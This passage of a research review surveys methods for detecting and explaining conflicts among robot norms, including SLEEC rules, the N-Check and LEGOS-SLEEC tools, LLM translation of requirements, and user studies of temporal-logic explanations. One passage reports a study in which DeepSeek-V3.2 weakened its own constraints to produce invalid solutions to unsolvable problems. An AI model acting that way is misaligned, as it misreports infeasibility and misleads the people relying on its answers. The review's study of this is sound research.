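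Most of the evaluation measured translation. On 70 requirements, the best of the four models gave the intended meaning 68.5% of the time unaided and 78.6% with the best combination of aids, which included similar examples with known translations. On 36 harder sentences it scored 75%, but only 50% after the researchers removed stored examples that resembled the test sentences. If errors were independent, a model with 78.6% accuracy would translate all five norms in a set correctly only about 30% of the time.

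The test of conflict detection used only one set of three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The tool correctly found a conflict. The second requirement was then reworded in five ways. One rewording gave the same correct result. The tool turned two others, including "no request shall be granted", into "there are no requests". The solver still reported a conflict, but for the wrong reason, because "there are no requests" contradicts the third requirement even without the first. For the last two, one version of the tool joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removes the conflict.

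The mistranslation shows one benefit of displaying a core in the engineer's own words. An engineer who read that "no request shall be granted" conflicts with "some request will be made" could see that the two sentences are compatible and would have reason to suspect the translation. Andresel and colleagues did not test whether engineers notice this.

Returning a conflict to the language model is risky because the model can remove a real conflict by changing a correct formula. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, measured how often this happens with problems such as seating plans and work schedules. Fourteen of the problems had no solution. When the solver returned only the message that it had found no solution, DeepSeek-V3.2 weakened its own constraints and produced an invalid solution to 11 of the 14, compared with one when the message included a minimal conflict. A second model made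 no such mistakes with either message.

The conflict may not explain all of this improvement. The message that contained it also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if the problem really had no solution, and the shorter message did not. That instruction alone might have been enough to produce the improvement, but Sarkar did not test it separately.

In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a language model helps repair a drone's specification instead of explaining it. A solver traces an infeasible set of constraints back to parts of the specification. For each part, the language model chooses whether to relax the condition or its timing, and an optimiser calculates by how much. The owner of a robot that runs errands would probably want to make that choice themselves, since it determines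 whether the robot breaks a rule or arrives late.

Other systems use a language model to write the explanation. The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* turns minimal goal conflicts into conversational answers, for instance that a parent who wants time to cook dinner would have to cancel a sports match. It also suggests questions for users to ask, because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of any.

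Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, measured how much of a minimal conflict a language model keeps when it puts the conflict into words. One of their programs plans university degrees. A student might ask why the plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in the fourth of six semesters. The program adds that request as a constraint, and the solver finds eight others that rule it out. The main reason is that a compulsory autumn course requires a spring course, which requires Programming Fundamentals. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in the fourth semester, which is in spring, the spring course would fall in the sixth, leaving no autumn semester for the autumn course.

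Templates turn each constraint into a sentence, and GPT-4o combines the sentences into a paragraph. Given a plain list, it mentioned on average 64% of the reasons for degree plans and 69% for construction-style project schedules. When the prompt also showed which constraints were connected, the figures rose to 84% and 85%. Showing the connections made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, since the model included nearly all of them either way. The choice of GPT-4o dates from March 2025, so newer models may leave out less.

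If any member of a minimal conflict is removed, the rest can be satisfied together. A paragraph that leaves out one of the eight reasons therefore doesn't explain why the request is impossible, unless the student can supply the missing one.

The solver also guards against invented reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the plan and the course data and asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in the third semester. It replied that placing the course there would violate the prerequisites of other courses, but the solver found no conflict, and the third semester would have been just as good.

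The Gunning fog index uses sentence length and long words to estimate how many years of education a reader needs. The explanations of degree plans scored about 21 years with either prompt, although they were intended for undergraduates.

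## Case studies of norm sets written by ethicists, lawyers and engineers

Most of the instructions in the robot demonstrations came from the researchers, who knew in advance which ones clashed. Norms for a system in actual use are more likely to come from several people with different training, who may all miss a clash. The largest collection of such norms may be the rules about social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) matters, an idea that Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022. These rules govern how a system responds to events, not what the system is for. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a SLEEC rule as a default rule, possibly followed by "hedge clauses" for special circumstances.

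### The rule language

Five words give each rule its structure:

- "When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, sometimes with a condition.
- "Then" introduces the response, which is something the system must do or must not do.
- "Within" sets a deadline for doing something, or the length of a ban.
- "Unless" introduces an exception, which may require a different response.
- "Otherwise" introduces a fallback, which becomes due if the system misses the first deadline.

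Conditions and exceptions refer to measures, which are values the system can read, such as whether a person is undressed.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a principle becomes a rule. Their example is ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Human autonomy is too abstract for a robot to act on, so the people writing the rules choose a proxy for it, in this case the person's assent. They then match the proxy to something the robot can detect, which here is a spoken answer. Two of the resulting rules are:

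- A1: when the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- A2: when someone is lying on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. A1 requires a call by minute 3, and A2 forbids any call until minute 4. Each rule is sensible by itself, but they conflict when the two emergencies happen almost together.

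Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In an example from Assadi and Inverardi's *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains on request, unless the person is undressed, unless the person is highly distressed. Calinescu and colleagues give priority to the outermost exception that applies, so the robot would open the curtains for someone who is both undressed and highly distressed.

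The ordinary definition of a minimal conflict works for SLEEC rules because each exception is part of its rule. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives these rules a logical form that also suits SAT solvers and logic programs, which robot developers already have.

### Three ways for a rule set to fail

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* introduces N-Check, a method that tests a whole set of SLEEC rules for several kinds of defect. The LEGOS-SLEEC tool runs the tests.

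A rule is in vacuous conflict if no run that obeys all the rules triggers it. For example, a robot can obey the two camera rules only by staying out of the shop.

A rule is in situational conflict if some feasible situation triggers it and has no continuation that obeys every rule. A situation is feasible if the system has not yet broken a rule, and the situation may specify some later measurements as well as the past. Having no such continuation is the same as having no compliant plan from that point on, with the situation in the place of D. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, in which no situation that triggers the rule has such a continuation.

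The definition concerns satisfiability, not realizability. When the person falls and refuses help, A1 and A2 do not conflict until the alarm sounds, because it may stay silent.

A set of rules is too restrictive if no run can obey them all and also achieve a purpose the designers listed. Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of the call, but its designers want it to stay for at least 30 minutes after a fall. The robot has to leave by minute 25, so the two rules and the purpose form a minimal conflict. The test covers runs in all circumstances, so in the medicine errand, N2 to N5 would not count as too restrictive for fetching medicine, because a robot with cash could obey them and still bring the medicine home.

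### Finding a situational conflict

An artificial example from the same work shows how timing can create a conflict:

- C1: when the robot has called support, then open the curtains within 40 minutes.
- C2: when someone who is not undressed asks for the curtains to be opened, then do not open them within 30 minutes.

The robot calls support at minute 1, so under C1 it has until minute 41 to open the curtains. At minute 11 the curtains are still shut, and someone who is dressed asks the robot to open them. C2 now forbids opening them until minute 41, which covers all the time left under C1.

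If the request had come at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40 and the robot could have complied in the last minute. It could also have avoided the conflict by opening the curtains in the first ten minutes. A situational conflict therefore means only that the robot can no longer obey every rule, and the robot may still be to blame for that.

To find such conflicts, a program must look for a situation in which every continuation breaks a rule. A single satisfiability test cannot do this directly, because it looks for one run that works. Each obligation in this language covers an unbroken stretch of time, and N-Check relies on this. An obligation is active if its rule has been triggered and the robot has neither met nor violated it. An active obligation is forced if the robot has no other way to satisfy the rule, for instance because the rule has no fallback or the fallback is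 impossible. An obligation to do something is blocked if a forced ban on the same action lasts at least until the obligation's deadline. A ban is blocked if the robot is forced to do the banned action before the ban ends.

N-Check reports a conflict when a situation triggers a rule whose response and any fallbacks are all blocked. In the curtain example, neither rule has a fallback, so the robot must meet both obligations, and each blocks the other. If C1 ended with "otherwise tell a carer within 5 minutes", the robot would no longer have to open the curtains. It could leave them shut past the first deadline and then tell a carer without breaking either rule.

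These definitions are circular because whether one obligation is forced can depend on whether another is blocked, and vice versa. The solver handles this by expanding the definitions only as far as needed.

The test is sound, meaning that a blocked response always implies a real conflict, but it can miss a conflict in which no response is blocked yet. Suppose a care robot must not make phone calls for five minutes after giving someone medicine, and it gave a dose one minute ago. The resident now asks it to call her daughter, which it must do within five minutes. Another medicine also falls due now, and the robot must give it within three minutes. The current ban ends four minutes from now, which on its own would leave a minute for the call. But whenever the robot gives the second medicine, it starts a new ban that lasts until at least five minutes from now, so the conflict is already unavoidable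 even though neither obligation is blocked individually.

The researchers call such conflicts transitive and leave them to future work. By their definitions, N-Check would find a conflict in the later situation where the robot gives the second medicine. However, giving the medicine is already a fact in that situation, so the explanation would omit the rule that required it.

Another limitation is that a blocked obligation always involves a single action that one rule requires and another forbids. The norms of the medicine errand conflict without any such action. N-Check's input doesn't describe what actions do, so it could find this conflict only if somebody added rules describing how the shop works.

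### From a proof to an explanation

Once LEGOS-SLEEC has found a situational conflict, it produces an explanation in four steps:

1. It adds the events and measurements of the situation to the rules as facts.
2. It runs the solver again. No run satisfies both the facts and the rules, so the solver produces a proof of unsatisfiability.
3. It works backwards through the proof from the final contradiction and discards every step on which the contradiction does not depend.
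4. It traces the remaining steps back to the rules and highlights the clauses that the proof used.

In the curtain case, the proof would use C1 to derive that the robot opens the curtains at some moment between minutes 1 and 41. The situation rules out the moments before minute 11, and C2 rules out the rest.

In one published example, a deaf patient falls at the same moment as a robot calls for support. The output lists these events and measurements, followed by the rule in conflict, which requires the robot to keep the patient company. It then gives the rule that forbids this when the robot calls for support, under the words "Because of the following SLEEC rule". The output therefore includes the facts that make the two norms conflict, which a core of norms alone would omit.

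*Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) describes the proofs in detail. A proof also guards against errors in the solver, because a program can check every step. Without a proof, a program can check a run that the solver finds, but not a report that no run exists.

However, this check cannot detect mistakes in translating the rules into logic. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports that translating SLEEC rules for another solver, cvc5, exposed a few bugs in the original translation that could produce wrong results. N-Check's soundness theorem applies to the method and does not rule out errors in the program.

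Feng and colleagues tested the proofs on 52 unsatisfiable problems from eight systems, half of them situational conflicts. Recording a proof added an average of 0.03 seconds, and trimming always cut the file size by more than half. In the one conflict from ALMI, trimming shortened the proof from 664 steps to 137. That is still far too long for most readers, so the tool's users see only the rules, the highlighted clauses and the situation.

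The explanation is not guaranteed to be minimal. Trimming removes the steps that one proof does not need, but a different proof might use fewer rules. Within each step, the program tries to reduce the set of facts the step depends on until the set stops shrinking or time runs out. Neither procedure tests whether removing a rule would make the remaining rules satisfiable together. The results are unsatisfiable cores, and many may be minimal because they are so small. A core of two rules is minimal unless one of them is impossible to obey on its own in that situation. The deletion procedure could check whether cores this small are minimal with a few more tests.

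### Nine systems and 233 rules

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* applied N-Check to norms for nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the norms in small groups. Each group included technical and non-technical members, who reviewed their norms by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran N-Check.

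| System | What it does | Rules | Exceptions | Situational conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Assists elderly and disabled people at home | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| ASPEN | Diagnoses and treats diseased trees | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| AutoCar | Gives emergency vehicles priority over self-driving cars | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| BSN | Monitors patients through body sensors | 29 | 4 | 0 |
| DressAssist | Helps people get dressed | 31 | 39 | 1 |
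| CSI-Cobot | Makes factory robots safe to work with | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| DAISY | Guides hospital emergency patients through triage | 26 | 20 | 1 |
| DPA | Checks data agreements against EU privacy law | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD | Keeps drivers of partly automated cars attentive | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The tool found 20 situational conflicts, and the groups judged all of them genuine. Each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures. A person reading the rules would therefore have to imagine a rare combination of circumstances to notice the conflict. Analysing each system took about 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop.

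The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the groups had already removed any during their review. The groups had read carefully but still missed all 20 situational conflicts, which is good evidence that people need help finding them, though it doesn't show that people understand the tool's explanations.

The tool also found two cases of restrictiveness, both in SafeSCAD, where the rules prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes. Eight rules were redundant. In 38 cases the rules were insufficient, meaning they allowed something undesirable. These counts add up to 68, although the abstract gives 62 issues and one table gives 63. The groups rejected six further reports of insufficiency as spurious.

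According to the study, the explanations helped the groups by directing them to the relevant rules and clauses and describing when each conflict arises. But the people who wrote the rules and judged the explanations were co-authors of the study. The researchers kept them separate from the colleagues who developed N-Check, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The study had no control group, so it's unclear how well the same people would have done with only a list of the conflicting rules. ALMI is the only system the study lists as deployed, and the others were prototypes or designs.

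### How people repaired the rules

In theory, a repair is a set of norms to give up. The groups in the study rarely gave up anything. Across all types of defect they made 87 changes to their rules:

| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a rule | 52 | 60% |
| Refined a rule | 20 | 23% |
| Deleted a rule | 9 | 10% |
| Merged rules | 6 | 7% |

The study gives no separate figures for conflicts. Many of the added rules were probably meant to fix insufficiency, because adding a rule cannot resolve a conflict by itself. SafeSCAD may be a better guide, because half of its defects were situational conflicts. Its group refined nine rules, added six, merged four and deleted two. Minimal correction sets identify which rules it would be enough to change, but these groups mostly preferred rewriting a rule to deleting it.

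In ALMI, Calinescu and colleagues resolve the clash between the smoke alarm and the refusal of help by shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one. The robot can then always call after the ban ends and before the deadline for reporting a fire, but it might still have to wait up to a minute. An exception for fires would let it call at once, and they describe the finished robot as giving the alarm priority in this way.

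The ALMI rules were also too restrictive. Under A2, the robot could not call support for someone lying unresponsive on the floor, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The repair bans the call only when the person responds and refuses. Resolving a conflict can therefore require changing the machine as well as its norms, since the robot now needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

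Feng and colleagues recorded which parts of an explanation people used when making repairs. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and a medical doctor worked through the problems from the eight systems. Each explanation contained two to four rules. For situational conflicts, the paper reports that participants used 25 of the 31 highlighted clauses but only nine of the 20 events in the situations. The highlighting was evidently relevant, but descriptions of situations may contain more events than people need. Again, the study did not compare these participants with people who lacked the highlighting, and the highlighting itself may have led participants to edit those clauses.

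A core also leaves open which side should give way, and the people who make that decision may not represent everyone affected. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, used LEGOS-SLEEC on the body sensor network from the earlier study. This time they translated the system's ordinary tasks into rules along with its norms. The tool found a conflict between two rules:

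- Once a patient has limited their consent to partial tracking, do not track their vital signs outdoors.
- When outdoor tracking starts, carry it out within 300 seconds.

The norms conflict if the patient limits consent while outdoor tracking is starting. To resolve the conflict, two requirements engineers met with the system's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The group therefore removed the restriction on outdoor tracking and added requirements to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it.

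Silva Junior and colleagues present this as a successful negotiation, and the new requirements do offer some privacy. But the system still collects data outdoors from a patient who has withdrawn consent to it, and the meeting included no patient, ethicist or lawyer. The core helped the engineers find the conflict but did not show that one of the rules protected someone who was absent from the meeting.

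### Putting counterexamples into words

An older family of tools for SLEEC rules translates them into a formal language for timed processes and uses a program called a model checker to compare them two at a time. When two rules conflict, the model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends where the system cannot proceed without breaking a rule. Pairwise checks can miss conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined, such as those in the medicine errand.

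Counterexamples are also difficult to read. One pair of rules requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, and forbids the call during that time if the emergency level is low. The counterexample lists the name of the fall event, the emergency level and a row of "tock" symbols, one for each unit of time. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which gives the counterexample, the rules and a description of the system to a language model. The model describes a scenario in ordinary English, names the two conflicting rules and suggests two repairs.

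In a test, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired one set of rules with the language model and then another set without it. Every set had four deliberate errors, and the time limit was 25 minutes.

| Rules | Help from the language model | Errors fixed | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ASPEN | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
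| ALMI | No | 2 of 4 | Time ran out | 6 |
| ASPEN | No | 2 of 4 | Time ran out | 8 |

Practice does not explain this large difference, since both groups worked with the model first and without it second. Tiredness might explain part of it. With only two groups, chance or differences between the groups could also matter.

The model provided both an explanation and suggested repairs, so participants could have succeeded by copying a suggestion without understanding the conflict, although some suggestions had incorrect syntax. The comparison was with raw counterexamples, not with the highlighted rules of LEGOS-SLEEC, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation is better.

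Participants could resubmit their rules until the checker found no more errors. Rechecking catches repairs that leave the conflict in place, but not those that defeat the purpose of a norm. For example, a group could pass the check by deleting the duty to call for help after a fall.

### Problems that remain

Participants in both studies of LEGOS-SLEEC explanations asked for suggested repairs. Calinescu and colleagues give several reasons why repairs will be hard to automate. Stakeholders can interpret the same value differently, and values such as safety and autonomy sometimes compete. The stakeholders then have to agree on priorities, which a solver cannot derive from the rules. If they cannot agree, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the system, which they consider a good outcome.

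Stakeholders also need a criterion for when to stop looking for exceptions to a set of rules, and none exists yet. Alan Turing remarked that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A test for conflicts can confirm that two written rules clash when a smoke alarm sounds, but it cannot cover a circumstance for which the rules have no event or measure.

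A robot also needs current information about the facts its rules depend on, such as whether a person has consented. Consent may remain valid for days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors many times a second, so its designers must decide how often it should check that the person still agrees. If the robot relies on an outdated answer, it may report a conflict that no longer exists or miss a new one.

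Designers may not know an individual user's preferences or culture until the robot is in use. Calinescu and colleagues want robots to adapt their rules to such information without losing the guarantees that designers established beforehand. A new rule could create a conflict in a user's home, where no ethicist or engineer is present to interpret the explanation of that conflict.

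## Experiments on whether people understand and use these explanations

When norms conflict in someone's home, the owner has to make sense of the explanation alone. The easiest explanation for a program to produce is the solver's own output, a short list of formulas. Several experiments have tested how well people can read such formulas.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave short exercises in translating between English and linear temporal logic (LTL) to students on a university logic course and to 29 researchers who had already used LTL. In two classes, of 57 and 11 students, the students got about a quarter of the translations from LTL into English wrong, and 47% of those from English into LTL. The researchers got 15% wrong when translating into English and 28% wrong when translating into LTL.

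Half of the larger class and nine of the 11 students in the smaller one forgot that φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually. In the medicine errand, these students would probably read ¬camera U outside as a rule about the camera alone and miss that it also requires the robot to leave the shop.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). Without G, N2 (never leave with unpaid goods) becomes ¬(outside ∧ medicine ∧ ¬paid), which applies only to the first state, when the robot is still in the shop. A solver would then find no conflict, because the robot could take the medicine without paying and still satisfy all five formulas.

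Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the research to finite runs and to beginners. The table gives the share of wrong answers. Two figures in a cell come from two classes or, for the beginners, from two rounds of homework.

| Task | Students taught LTL | Researchers at a symposium | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a run satisfies a formula | 2%, 3% | 8% | 27%, 20% |
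| Describe a formula in English | 16%, 16% | 20% | 48%, 39% |
| Write a formula | 21%, 25% | 34% | 66%, 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The researchers also had no introduction to the finite version of LTL, which fewer than half of them said they knew well. But every group found it easiest to judge a single run and hardest to write a formula.

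*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which people only judge runs. It starts with several candidate formulas, perhaps from a language model, for one English sentence. A program finds runs that satisfy one candidate but not another, and the user decides whether each run fits what they meant. For N5 (camera off in the shop), the program could show a robot that stays in the shop forever with its camera off. If the owner thinks this robot obeys the rule, the program can discard ¬camera U outside without the owner having to read the formula.

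The participants had essentially no knowledge of LTL. They judged a median of 13 runs for a sentence with nine candidate meanings, 10 for one with seven, and 8 for one with three. At that rate, an owner would have to judge 40 to 65 runs to settle the meaning of five norms. That may be reasonable for rules a robot will follow for years, but not for a single errand.

### Judging what a specification allows

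A minimal conflict is a claim about every run the formulas allow, so understanding it takes more than reading each formula correctly. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could reason about all the plans that satisfy a specification. Their 62 participants included members of the public and some experts in formal methods. Each judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express numerical limits and time intervals.

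For each specification, participants could answer that every plan satisfying it would win, that some such plan would lose, or that no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The English kept the structure of the formula and only replaced its symbols with words, so the symbols were probably not the main difficulty. If a robot translated its norms in this way, its owner might prefer the translation but understand the norms no better.

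People also tended to approve whatever specification they saw, so they were usually right about those that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An owner with the same habit might think of one plan that seems to obey every norm and conclude that the robot is mistaken. Experience helped somewhat, but participants who knew formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

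In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether exploring examples would help. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw routes before they answered. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three routes that satisfied it and won, and to call it invalid, one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes satisfied the specification. A control group drew nothing.

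The two drawing groups were right 66% and 67% of the time, and the control group 62%. These differences were not significant, although with about 15 people per group the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The result is a reason for caution about tools that let a user play against a counterstrategy, since these also rely on people learning from their own made-up examples. But those tools give more help, because they can block an illegal move and display the rule it would break.

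### Whether conflicts help people choose

Eifler tested goal conflicts stated in ordinary words with crowd workers, who had to choose among goals that could not all be achieved. The three tasks were delivering packages, planning a parent's afternoon, and operating a Mars rover. Each task had 13 or 14 goals, each worth a certain number of points. Participants selected goals, and the software returned a plan or reported that none existed. They could revise their selection as often as they liked for up to 30 minutes. They received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50, depending on their best score.

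Eifler randomly assigned newcomers to two groups, only one of which could ask questions. Participants in that group could ask why a plan did not achieve a goal or why a selection was impossible, and the software answered with the conflicts. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points, so participants had to work out the best trade-off themselves.

The group with explanations had a higher average score throughout all three tasks, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The table gives the p-value for the difference at three moments. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect.

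| Task | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the package task, people without explanations stopped improving earlier than people with them. In the rover task, people with explanations made faster progress at first, but the others caught up. Eifler attributes this partly to experience, because people who had already used the explanations in another task did better with the rover than newcomers. But people who choose to come back may also be more capable or more motivated.

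Eifler excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions. This weakens the study because people in the other group could not ask questions, so none of them could be excluded for this reason. Counting all exclusions, the study left out 31 of the 139 people who joined the explanation group and five of the 92 in the other group. If those who ignored the explanations were also less motivated, removing them raised the group's average. To measure the benefit of offering explanations, a study would have to include everyone who had access to them, whether or not they used them.

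The comparison group also received no explanations. The study is therefore evidence that showing people conflicts is better than giving them no explanation, but not that it is better than, say, listing the largest sets of goals that can be achieved together.

Participants rated the explanations at about six out of seven for helpfulness. But when Eifler asked both groups how confident they were that they knew which goals could be achieved together, their answers did not clearly differ. People may have used the conflicts to improve one plan after another without forming a general picture of the task. Or they may have understood more and also become more aware of how complicated it was.

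Participants wanted explanations most when they had no plan. They asked at least one question after 57% to 71% of impossible selections, depending on the task, compared with 51% to 53% of selections that produced a plan. An owner whose robot has no compliant plan is in the same position as a participant who made an impossible selection.

The people who received no explanations described what they would have liked to ask. About 16% of their answers in effect asked for goal conflicts, which suggests that such explanations are fairly natural. Another 14% were about how the task worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A conflict that lists only goals does not contain this information, so these people would probably have wanted some of the facts too.

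### Conflicts in conversation

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* tested whether a language model makes goal conflicts more useful. The 131 crowd workers had 15 minutes to plan a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 activities, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. The best possible plan was worth 27 points and left out six activities. Sixty-six of the workers could ask questions in a chat, while the other 65 chose questions from a menu and received answers built from templates. Both interfaces used the same conflicts.

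Chat users scored 20.8 points on average and menu users 20.5, a difference that was not significant. Ten chat users and nine menu users found the best plan. However, chat users gave significantly higher ratings on the two questions about how helpful the explanations were.

Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, while menu users showed no such relationship. The researchers see this as a sign that people who engage with the chat benefit from it. But participants chose how many questions to ask, so the more attentive ones may have both asked more and planned better.

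By far the most common type of question in the chat was whether some goal could be added to the current plan, often because the software had suggested it. The basic answer is yes or no, so a person could make progress by testing one goal after another without learning why any of them clashed. That may be the sensible approach when there are 224 conflicts.

The chat used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer models would probably converse better. The researchers reviewed 100 questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check the accuracy of its conflict summaries, although language models can leave out members of a conflict when describing it in a paragraph. The study also had no group without explanations, because Eifler and colleagues had already made that comparison in an earlier study, so it adds evidence about how to present conflicts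 but not about whether presenting them helps.

### Dialogues about an unavoidable violation

The goals in these planning experiments were not norms, since skipping a music lesson, for example, is not wrong. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues asked people about the ShopWorld robot, which had to break a rule because it could afford only one of the two items its owner wanted.

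The study had 89 participants from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each read five short dialogues between a person and the robot, in one of three versions:

- The full version gave the ShopWorld program's answers in natural English, including its replies to follow-up questions.
- The literal version had the same content but inserted barely translated formulas, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".
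- The brief version consisted of sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." It did not name the rules or describe the alternative.

After each dialogue, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The full version scored significantly higher than the other two on both questions about understanding. On trust, it scored significantly higher than the literal version (p = 0.004), but its advantage over the brief version was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The literal and brief versions did not differ significantly on any question.

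The full and literal versions had the same content, so comparing them tests the effect of wording alone. Two differences between the studies may explain the apparent conflict with Siu and colleagues, who found that plain English was no better than formulas. Their English text had the same structure as the formulas, much like the literal version here, while the full version used ordinary sentences. They also checked people's answers, whereas Kasenberg and colleagues asked people whether they felt they understood.

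The comparison with the brief version is harder to interpret because that version was also less specific and written by hand. Participants rated the more detailed answer higher, but this does not show that the program chose the right details.

None of the versions contained a minimal conflict, because the ShopWorld program reports that a request is impossible but gives no reason. So although participants read about a violation the robot could not avoid, they did not rate any explanation of why it was unavoidable.

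### Leaving out irrelevant facts

The people who write a robot's rules also need to understand conflicts. In an early version of the LEGOS-SLEEC tool, the description of a conflict gave the value of every measure, such as whether a person was undressed, at every moment. Users complained that most of these values were irrelevant. A new version shows only the measures that appear in the triggers or exceptions of the conflicting rules.

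*LEGOS-SLEEC* compared the two versions with four practitioners. Each resolved one conflict with the old version and another with the new version. One conflict came from ALMI, the home-care robot, and the other from SafeAD, a system that monitors drivers' attention. The table shows the time, presumably in minutes, that each person took to understand and resolve each conflict.

| Participant | Old version | New version |
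|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 (ALMI) | 2.49 (SafeAD) |
| Doctor | 1.50 (ALMI) | 1.15 (SafeAD) |
| Software engineer | 3.51 (SafeAD) | 2.42 (ALMI) |
| Philosopher | 3.39 (SafeAD) | 2.36 (ALMI) |

The new version cut the number of measures from 15 to three for ALMI and from 21 to three for SafeAD, and all four people were faster with it. A difference in difficulty between the conflicts cannot explain the faster times, because two people used the new version on each conflict. Practice cannot fully explain them either, because two people started with each version, although the text and the table differ on which two.

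Chance could still explain this result. If each person were equally likely to be faster with either version, the probability of all four being faster with the new one would be 1 in 16. On ALMI, the doctor was faster with the old version than either of the people who used the new one, so individual differences were large.

The new version also completed rules automatically as people typed. The researchers acknowledge that this saved some of the time, so we can't tell how much the shorter explanation saved. They measured how quickly people resolved a conflict but did not assess the quality of the resulting rules, and a quick repair could weaken a norm that somebody needs.

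### Short explanations and step-by-step ones

Many programs that compute conflicts aim for small ones, on the assumption that an explanation with fewer members is easier to follow. Siu and colleagues ran the closest test of this assumption, using specifications with 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Neither measure significantly predicted whether people answered correctly, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on the more complex specifications. The range was narrow, and even the simplest specifications may have been too hard for many participants. The study also used whole specifications rather than minimal conflicts of different sizes.

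The rover task was the only one of Eifler's three tasks in which explanations had no significant effect. It had 102 conflicts, almost all involving only two or three goals. The other tasks had fewer than 40 each, and many of those involved four or more goals. Many small conflicts may therefore be harder to use than fewer, larger ones, but the tasks also differed in other ways, including the rover's combination of limited energy and time windows.

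What an explanation leaves out probably matters more than how short it is. The LEGOS-SLEEC practitioners were faster when the explanation left out measures unrelated to the conflict, but the ShopWorld participants gave lower ratings to the brief version, which left out the rules themselves.

A list of conflicting norms also leaves out the reasoning that connects them. An explanation could supply it by breaking the contradiction into small steps, each of which uses only a few norms or facts. For the conflict {N1, N2, N4}, the steps might be:

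1. The robot has to bring the medicine home, and it has to pay for it first (N1 and N2).
2. It has no cash, so it has to pay by card.
3. Only the service desk takes the card, and the wait there is forty minutes, so the robot cannot leave before twenty to six.
4. The walk home takes half an hour, so the robot arrives at ten past six, which is too late (N4).

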